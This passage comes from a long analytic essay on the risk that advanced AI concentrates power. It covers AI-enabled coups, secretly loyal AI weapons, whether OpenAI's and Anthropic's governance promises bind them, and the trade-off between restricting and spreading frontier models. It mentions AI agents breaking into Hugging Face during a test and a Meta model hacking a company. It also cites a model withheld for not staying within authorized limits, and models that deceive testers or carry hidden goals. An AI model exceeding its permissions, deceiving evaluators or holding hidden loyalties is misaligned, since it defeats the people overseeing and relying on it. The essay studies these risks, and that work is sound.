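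Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, is more worried about the AI systems themselves. According to the introduction to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview recorded in September 2025, a few AI minds could end up controlling robot armies and the information people see. Nobody yet knows how to specify those minds' values. If he is right, a leader who used AI to take over a country might not keep control of it for long.

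Amodei and Altman deserve credit for including companies like their own among the dangers, but their warnings also fit their companies' interests. Amodei's ranking supports his case for staying ahead of China, and OpenAI has a place in a world where no single lab has too much power. In 2015, Altman and Musk feared that one company would become too powerful, and they responded by starting another, OpenAI. So we can't tell from a sincere warning whether its author will accept limits on their own power.

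### Reasons to doubt it

Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high". It bases this on scenarios and on the history of coups carried out by people. The lack of cases is weak evidence about the future, since the AI systems Forethought describes didn't exist in 2025. But nobody has been able to check whether the steps in the scenarios would work, and each scenario depends on several of them working.

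We also don't know how often AI systems would refuse to take part. In the 2026 tests, some stopped or hesitated when they identified a target as real, and others carried on. So a country couldn't yet rely on AI systems to refuse in the way it relies on its soldiers to.

Competition is another reason for doubt. As long as the leading companies are only a few months apart, each can soon match the others' abilities. They could also check one another's systems. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with only one leading project, though it thinks executives and officials could still misuse their positions if there were several.

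Suppose that one company supplies all of an army's autonomous weapons, and there is a 5% chance (another invented number) that its systems have a hidden loyalty. If three companies each supply a third, and each independently has the same 5% chance, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 14%, but the chance that two or more are compromised is only about 0.7%. Three suppliers are much safer, provided that the other two-thirds of the army would stop the compromised third. They might not act in time, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power. And if all three suppliers built their weapons with the same company's AI, a single hidden loyalty could affect the whole army.

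Competition between companies offers less protection against a head of state, who can buy from all of them. A president with an obedient robot army doesn't need better AI than the companies have. Runaway progress in AI research could also end the competition.

Armies may also be slow to adopt AI, which is what *AI as Normal Technology* would predict. Amodei, writing about jobs, accepts that AI will take years to spread through some businesses, but thinks this only delays its effects. Armies could be slower still because they have to buy and test physical machines. Robots are also still expensive. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1.

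Slow adoption of AI weapons makes it less likely that anyone could soon use obedient or secretly loyal ones to take over a country, and it gives legislators time to write rules. It helps less against someone who uses exclusive access to powerful AI to plan a conventional coup. A war could also end the delay, because a country that is losing may adopt the weapons quickly and put off dealing with the risk of a coup.

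### Seizing power to prevent a coup

Fear of a coup can become a reason to attempt one. If the head of an AI company thinks a rival or the president is about to seize power permanently, they may see taking power first as self-defense. The other side may think the same about them. This is like the trust dilemma between the United States and China, except that whoever acts first might never face retaliation.

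Forethought hopes that a broad consensus can prevent a seizure of power. If people don't know who will be able to seize power, even powerful people have good reason to want safeguards. But the heads of the leading AI companies already know that they are far more likely than most people to be in that position.

The leaders of AI companies have a selfish reason to support safeguards. If six leaders each have an equal chance of ending up in control, each has a five in six chance of living under one of the others. This may not persuade a leader who is well ahead, so it would be better to agree on the safeguards before any company gets that far.

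A leader who fears a rival's coup can support outside audits, several suppliers for the army, and a court veto over the army's autonomous weapons. These measures would also restrain the leader who supports them, so they can work even if nobody knows in advance which leader is dangerous.

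## Whether those who hold the power can be bound by their promises

A careful builder usually promises to use its power only for safety. It makes this promise early, when it has little power to misuse and needs money, staff and public trust. Once it has that power, it could gain far more by breaking the promise, and fewer people can object if AI has replaced much of its staff.

Suppose a company promises to pause for three months whenever its safety work falls behind. In its first year, a pause might cost it a few million dollars, and breaking the promise could easily cost it more if staff and backers left as a result. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a three-month pause cost a company of that size a fifth of its revenue, breaking the promise would save it about $3.4 billion. A good reputation is also worth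 more to a large company, but perhaps its value doesn't grow as much as the savings from breaking the promise.

Sincerity helps, but sincere people can change their minds, or lose their jobs to people who never made the promise. A promise is more reliable if outsiders can check whether the company is keeping it, if somebody can punish a breach, and if the company needs someone else's consent to change it. A contract usually meets all three conditions, while a safety policy that a company writes for itself may meet none.

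### OpenAI's nonprofit and its cap on profits

In 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit whose leaders were discussing a new company that could raise more money. That September, Sutskever wrote to Musk, for himself and Brockman, that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want to control it, but they feared that he would keep control once the company made real progress, whatever he intended at the time. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk answered that they could either start something themselves or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

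In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It suggested that this might apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Few companies have promised anything like this, and if every developer kept such a promise, the race would end before its most dangerous stage. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and in the eight years since, it has not stopped competing with any rival in order to assist it.

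In 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit, set up a company under its control and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which is when investors would most want the cap removed.

OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025 and gave its investors ordinary shares. Altman had argued that the cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many. He had a point, since competition also limits profits. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares, which could pay for a lot of charity but doesn't limit what anyone else can earn.

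The nonprofit's control of the company lasted longer than the cap. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended that control, but dropped it in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal authority over charities. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors. Public officials could defend this part of the original promise, while the cap depended on people who stood to gain from removing it.

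Legal control can still be weak in practice. The nonprofit's board had the right to replace its chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. When it dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the witnesses who described concerns about his truthfulness at a 2026 trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*.

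Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he sued claiming that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" to get rich. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reports that he wanted both men removed and more than $100 billion paid to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that he was trying to help his own company, xAI. After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

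The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. A time limit on suing is reasonable in most disputes, but it works poorly when a company abandons a promise in stages. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to capped profits to ordinary shares over ten years, and a donor who waited to see whether each change was a betrayal could easily have waited too long.

### Anthropic's trust

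Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, gave much of the power over their board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, explains that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors it elects could.

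The seven founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. A trust that others can overrule may still be useful, because it would be hard to overrule it quietly at a listed company.

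According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the arrangement insulates Anthropic from investor pressure. That helps if investors would push the company to rush. But if the founders became reckless, investors would have little chance of stopping them, and the trust would be the main obstacle inside the company.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Other people can sue if the company's AI injures them, but not because its directors failed to weigh their interests.

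### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer commit to pausing when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and promised instead to publish safety goals and grade its own progress. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, no longer thought it made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others rush ahead.

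Tech Trenches accepts Kaplan's logic and acknowledges that Anthropic made the change openly. It objects that Anthropic had a rule that could have prevented a release and replaced it with one that only documents the release, even though nobody forced the company to do this.

Kaplan's reason is hard to dismiss, but it would justify dropping almost any promise to stop. Anthropic exists because its founders believed that others would build dangerous AI anyway. Anyone who believes this can always say that a pause would let someone worse take the lead, and the excuse is more convincing when rivals are closer. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the pledge. It either hadn't thought through the consequences of keeping the pledge, or had expected the others to make and keep similar ones.

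A defender could say that voluntary policies can be useful even if they are temporary, because they let companies try out safety practices that legislators can later require of everyone. This is a good reason to write such policies, but it means that outsiders should treat them as drafts of a law, not as a substitute for one.

### What would make Anthropic stop

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise goes further than the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, because it has no exception for competitors, but it sets no test for whether AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he would notice if it couldn't.

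Part of the difficulty is that Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers do. If a model deceives its testers, he can conclude that the company trained it badly and should do better next time. That will often be right, but someone who reasons this way can explain any number of failures without ever deciding that the whole project is unsafe.

Estimates of the risk don't settle the question either. Infobae reports that a safety leader at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills every human at more than 10%. Amodei could answer that the figure includes other companies' mistakes, and that better choices would lower it. He may also mean "safely" relative to what would happen if Anthropic stopped. In that case, the more dangerous its rivals were, the more easily Anthropic would count as safe, and the less likely the promise would be to stop it.

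To make the promise testable, Anthropic would have to say in advance which results would change its mind. For example, it could promise to stop if outside researchers repeatedly found hidden goals in its models that its own tests had missed, and two further rounds of training failed to remove them. It would also have to let someone else judge whether those conditions had been met.

Anthropic's existing policy shows why it matters who judges whether a threshold has been crossed. The policy contains a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed it. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have done so already, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the company would publish its own account of where it stood.

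### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September promise to let in outside evaluators gives other people a way to check. By mid-October, six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and access roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can't block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. The researchers can say publicly whether they think a removal was justified.

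METR had already studied Anthropic under looser terms. It examined internal data for about eleven weeks for its November report on the speed of the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than it would like. McCandlish admitted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by arguing that the details would help other developers go faster.

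He may well be right, and better evaluators can't solve this problem. The evidence that would let the public check a company's claims about dangerous research can also help a rival do that research.

Security specialists disagreed about how much the six researchers could achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with what the company gave them to read. He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

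Bank examiners also work for agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes donations but no payment from the companies. They do give it access to their models, and Anthropic could end that access if it was willing to accept the bad publicity.

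### An accord, some laws and a constitution

Other recent attempts to bind AI companies differ a good deal in who stands behind them:

| | Who can check it | Who can enforce it | Who can repeal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Nobody | The company |
| White House Accord | Auditors and company boards | Nobody | Any signatory, for itself |
| California's and New York's safety laws | State officials, and partly the public | State attorneys general | The state, or Congress by overriding it |
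| Claude's constitution | Anyone, for public models; insiders, for the rest | The model, by refusing | Anthropic |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to internal controls and outside audits, but no court can enforce the agreement. A company that openly broke it would embarrass itself and might annoy the president. The companies may hire auditors to avoid this, but one that was ahead probably wouldn't give up its lead because an auditor was worried.

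State law is stronger. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the attorney general can now go to court over promises that used to depend on good will. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it by publishing the new version with its reasons. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. The fines are also small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

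Anthropic supported the laws in California and New York, and another in Illinois. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regulation closer to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, and the government could block a model that failed. Anthropic's summary of its proposed law, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that the duty to engage independent evaluators regularly would go beyond what California and New York require.

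Anthropic has been less consistent about whether federal law should override state law. Tech Trenches describes a draft federal bill that the company was promoting in October, which would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. The bill would have let a judge halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. After the draft became public, one of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would revise the part about the states. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

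*Claude's Constitution* instead tries to build the promise into the model. Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. If the training works, an executive who tried to misuse the company's AI would face something like the human refusals that have stopped coups.

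Anyone can test how the public versions of Claude respond to such requests, though a model might behave differently if the order were real. Models that Anthropic trains for specialized uses don't necessarily follow Claude's constitution. Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution, and it asks Claude not to resist retraining, so an executive planning a coup would change the instructions first. For now, the executive would need help from employees, who could refuse or warn others, so the protection the constitution offers still depends partly on them.

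### Promises that companies kept at a cost

A fair account should also include the promises that companies kept. According to Fudan University, Anthropic prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the Department of War demanded that the company lift these limits. Anthropic refused, and the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. This happened within days of the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

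The delay to Anthropic's next model also took engineers away from improving its models' abilities. The company moved dozens of them to security, alignment and similar work, and was moving over 100 more, according to UA.News. Smaller research projects continued, which made up for some of the lost time. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the dates, but concedes that something probably did slip, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its filing for investors, where a false statement can bring legal penalties.

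Lotz (2026) reports a further experiment in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that the company alone decides what qualifies.

OpenAI also gave up training time and a planned release in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It stopped more of its work in September after further trouble with its agents. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably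 stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

These decisions are good evidence that both companies will sometimes put safety ahead of sales, but weaker evidence that a promise can bind them. OpenAI stopped because its own systems had just caused trouble, and continuing would also have been commercially risky. Both companies could also decide for themselves when to start again.

The companies have mostly kept commitments when they could estimate the potential loss, such as one customer, even a very large one, or a delay of several weeks. They dropped promises that exposed them to almost unlimited losses. A cap on profits takes more from investors the more successful the company is, and a pledge to pause until safeguards are ready could keep a company from competing for years.

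Amodei's promise to stop is open-ended in this way. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic, in its filing, makes AI that improves AI central to its business and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. He concludes from the filing that Anthropic will do nothing on its own to slow the frontier beyond letting evaluators in. The six-week delay and the 14-day rule go a little further, but are still a long way from stopping.

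Amodei writes that letting big technology companies regulate themselves is not enough. He wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic could not repeal such a law when complying became expensive, and its rivals would have to obey it too. Tech Trenches objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford the wait far more easily than a newcomer, and notes that the proposal had no bill text or sponsor on 30 November.

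## Restricting advanced AI to a few or spreading it widely

A waiting period that only the richest AI companies can afford might make companies more careful, but it could also reduce their number. Whether having fewer companies is good depends on which of two dangers is greater. If many people hold a very powerful AI system, one of them may cause a disaster with it, through malice or by accident, but if only a few hold it, they may be able to dominate everyone else. Many measures that reduce one danger increase the other.

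A holder here means someone with full control of a system, who can run it for any purpose and remove its safeguards. A customer who pays to ask it questions isn't a holder, because the company that runs it can refuse to answer or close the account.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (somewhat harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck and notes that people can't un-invent a technology.

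His main example changes one fact of history. When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he didn't know how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can produce. In the example, anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea. A government could have closed the physics departments, but people would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Nobody could have rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would want to.

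Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and they can't reliably cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

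Bostrom guesses that halving the number of destructive people might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because with the worst technologies one such person is enough. He concludes that a general defense would require both policing that can stop almost anyone preparing a destructive act and global governance that can make states cooperate.

He pictures the policing as a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

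Bostrom warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a "single point of failure", since a regime with a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He calls even a system that governments built but kept switched off "turnkey totalitarianism". He doesn't recommend building one, or say whether the protection would be worth these risks. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* notes that critics often overlook a condition in his claim, that mass surveillance would be necessary only if a certain kind of technology appeared. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and sees dangers in relying too much on governance.

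An AI system that could help anyone make a deadly virus would resemble the easy bomb. But Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in another category, in which a few powerful actors have incentives to take risks at everyone's expense. Watching every citizen would do nothing to change those incentives. So Bostrom gives a good reason to keep some AI abilities from the public, but someone would also need to monitor the few who kept them.

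### The case for spreading it

In 2023, researchers, many with ties to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licenses to develop them. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard replied that their proposal could make things much worse if AI became as powerful as they feared.

A model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people will use it only for good. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the model itself from the public and offer a restricted service. But anyone with the full model can do far more than the customers of the service, including building better models, so everyone who wants power will try to get the full model. Rich organizations will train their own, criminals will steal one, and ambitious people will seek jobs at the companies or at the agency that grants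 the licenses. Howard expects that only people with a great deal of money or very few scruples will end up with the most powerful technology.

He would regulate dangerous uses of AI instead of its development. Governments could protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and require anyone who connects AI to such places to disclose it. Developers could publish their models, and the many people who want to prevent harm could use them to look for threats.

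Howard is right that restriction keeps some people out more than others, and may favor the unscrupulous. But he claims that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Rules about products and sensitive sites would probably not have covered this. Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 was below 1%. Far fewer people would accept that estimate today.

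Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, looked for a middle way later that year. According to Fortune (2023), he was responding to a manifesto for technological progress by the investor Marc Andreessen. Unchained quotes his complaint that both enthusiasts and pessimists have too many plans that would give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. He called this "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) added "democratic" to the list.

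Bostrom has argued since 2002 for developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against, and he gives disease monitoring and better air filters as examples. He and Buterin therefore agree on much of what to build. But Bostrom thinks protective technologies are not enough if attack remains easier than defense no matter how much people invest in defense.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defenses against misuse should be in the places attackers target. A model has no information about whether a persuasive email it writes will be used for advertising or fraud. Whether or not AI was involved, email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders. They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep the ability itself from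 spreading.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nonproliferation is brittle. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equally scarce ingredient, so restrictions delay its spread by a few months at most, and governments that want a longer delay will have to control more and more of what people may publish. If someone then finds a much cheaper way to train models, a society that relied on the restrictions will be unprepared.

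They also point out that software has for years been better than people at finding certain flaws in programs. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders can examine their own systems more closely than an attacker can. Encryption is another of their examples. The US government tried to restrict it because it would help criminals, but online banking now depends on it.

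Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions are painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and many schools and hospitals are still badly defended. Resilience also requires many agencies to cooperate, which they concede the federal government is not good at. This is a serious weakness, because a country that can't organize its own defenses will suffer most from an open release.

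Their conclusions don't depend entirely on the view that AI is an ordinary technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects that view but finds that their policies may still be correct, because slowing down defenders while adversaries improve their attacks would be dangerous.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg made the same case for superintelligence in August 2026. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

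Meta would benefit if people believed this. It makes products for billions of individuals, while its rivals concentrate on businesses. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the essay came out alongside Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg also asks the government not to delay American releases, even by a month, and to let companies train their models on the output of other models. He published the essay days after a Meta model hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

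Zuckerberg's interest doesn't make him wrong, but giving everyone an AI agent doesn't give everyone control of AI. Even if a billion people use Meta's agent, one company controls it, which is what Howard objected to. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what people tell their agents, but Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that Meta's current policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for new models, but Zuckerberg acknowledges that he controls the company as its founder.

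Open weights give people control, but someone with a laptop still can't match a company with a data center. Zuckerberg similarly worries that a company that let its AI improve itself might end up with more usable intelligence than everyone else combined. He wants Meta and others to build so much computing power that a minority of it is enough to keep their self-improving AI competitive, while the large majority serves people's individual goals. On his account, then, even sharing AI widely would require several companies to race to build self-improving AI, the most dangerous kind.

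### When defenders can't keep up

The comparison with lawyers works best for software. Once a defender finds a flaw, a fix can reach millions of computers quickly, though small organizations are often slow to install it. Zuckerberg adds that defenders will usually have more computing power than criminals, so they will get more out of the same model.

A virus is different, because knowing how it works doesn't protect anyone until somebody has made and delivered a vaccine. Bostrom imagines a technology that would let five semi-skilled people, after a year's work, release something that kills billions. He thinks civilization would probably last no more than a few years after that. He mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to get biological and nuclear weapons.

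Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would control the physical materials, speed up the approval of new medicines, and change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Controlling materials makes sense under any policy. Waiting for harmful cases is much riskier with open weights, because a company that changes its mind can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

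It therefore seems better to decide separately for each dangerous ability. A developer could give defenders a few months with a model that finds software flaws before releasing it, and wait much longer to release one that helps design biological viruses. Unfortunately, the same model may do both. The developer could try to remove the biological knowledge before publishing the weights, but as Howard points out, anyone can train an open model further on new data.

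### How many holders would be safest?

Some invented numbers show how the two dangers pull against each other. Say that each holder has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others, and that the chance of domination is 30% divided by the number of holders. With n holders, the two risks add up to

(1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 0.3/n.

| Holders | Disaster | Domination | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 31% |
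| 6 | 5.9% | 5% | 11% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.3% | 64% |

Six is the safest number here, but that result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each holder has only a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the safest number is about 17. If the chance is 10%, the safest number is two, and the two risks still add up to 34%. Someone who thinks a disaster would be five times as bad as domination, perhaps because it would kill everyone, should prefer two or three holders to six.

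Howard and Zuckerberg would reject the assumption that each new holder adds the same danger. If every holder also helps defend against the rest, the chance that any one of them causes a disaster might be 1% divided by the number of holders. A hundred holders would then pose a summed risk of about 1.3%, and having more holders would be better still.

The other assumption can fail too. If one of six companies is so far ahead that the others can't check it, the chance of domination may still be 30%. The two risks then add up to about 36%, more than with a single holder, because the other five companies add to the risk of disaster without making domination less likely.

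Nobody knows the true values, or even whether these are the right formulas. They probably differ from one ability to another. Anyone sure that AI should belong to everyone, or to one careful group, is relying on guesses about both dangers that no one has been able to test.

### One national project or several companies

Merging a country's frontier companies into one government project would end the race among them, so the project could take more care. If this reduced its chance of causing a disaster to 0.1% and the other numbers stayed the same, the summed risk would still be about 30%, nearly all of it from domination. Six competing companies would be that dangerous only if the race raised each one's chance of causing a disaster to almost 5%.

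A defender of the national project could say that 30% is far too high for a democracy, where courts and a legislature could oversee the project. That objection is fair if the courts and legislature have experts who can understand the project's work and secrecy doesn't keep those experts out. A merger in one country also leaves other countries' projects in place. An American project might have a Chinese rival but no domestic one, so the two governments could check each other without protecting their own citizens.

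Models from several companies are less likely to share the same flaw or the same values than models from one company. Howard cites Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that if only a handful of companies can build the best models, everyone will depend on the same few systems and be exposed to their weaknesses. He also warns that a board with the power to license frontier models could become the most powerful group in the world.

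### An international project

An international project would put several governments in charge of one system. One proposal is a multinational AGI consortium (MAGIC). According to BlockTempo, Buterin thinks that MAGIC could turn into a minimal world government, and that people don't seem to trust any particular way of running one. In his Twitter polls, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group control it. His followers don't represent the world's population, but governments would probably have the same doubts about one another.

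The project would be safer if no government could use the system alone. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for surveillance, in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates. If three rival governments each had an independent 50% chance of blocking an attempt to seize power with the AI, the chance of domination would fall from 30% to about 4%. Adding a 1% chance of disaster brings the total to just under 5%, less than half the total for six companies.

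These governments could also block one another when the project needed to act, and any of them might steal the system and leave. Everyone else would also have to stop building such systems, or the project would be just another competitor. The Baruch Plan failed over similar problems even though only one country had the bomb at the time, whereas several companies already have frontier AI.

### Shared access under audit

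A few developers could instead keep the models while many outsiders inspect them. This would keep the number of people who can misuse a system small while increasing the number who can notice an attempt at domination. The formula uses a single number for both groups. Auditors don't need unrestricted use of a model, and a court or legislature can examine records of its use without having a copy.

Zuckerberg proposes a limited form of this. Companies would give the government unfinished versions of their models, along with technical staff, so that it could repair important systems before the public got the finished version. This would help protect against hacking, but it would also give the most powerful models first to the government, which is one of the possible dictators he worries about. Giving the legislature's own experts and independent auditors the same early access would reduce this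 danger, though each additional copy could leak.

Inspection works only if somebody can act on what the inspectors find. The auditors now inside Anthropic can publish their concerns but can't stop the company from using a model.

### A halt

A halt would leave no one with superintelligence, so both risks would be zero while it held. But anyone who broke it in secret would become the only holder. Using the earlier numbers, the summed risk would then be 31%, so a halt would be safer than six companies if the chance of such a breach were below about 35%. Someone who broke a worldwide ban would probably be more careless than most. If their chance of causing a disaster were 20%, that threshold would fall to about 22%.

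Howard thinks that enforcing any limit on training would require watching everyone's computers, because the chips that train AI also run video games and people can combine them over the internet. But thousands of home computers are a poor substitute for a large data center, so a halt could begin with the data centers and might have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper. The people enforcing it would also have considerable power, but no superintelligence to help them keep it.

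The calculation leaves out what people would lose by waiting, such as new medicines. Bostrom thinks stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, but he supports giving up particularly dangerous lines of research. A halt on superintelligence would still let researchers use existing AI to look for cures and give governments time to strengthen hospitals and software before anyone builds something more dangerous.

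## Whether the end justifies the means

A company that rejects a halt because somebody else would break it is in much the same position as George, a chemist imagined by the philosopher Bernard Williams in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research more zealously.

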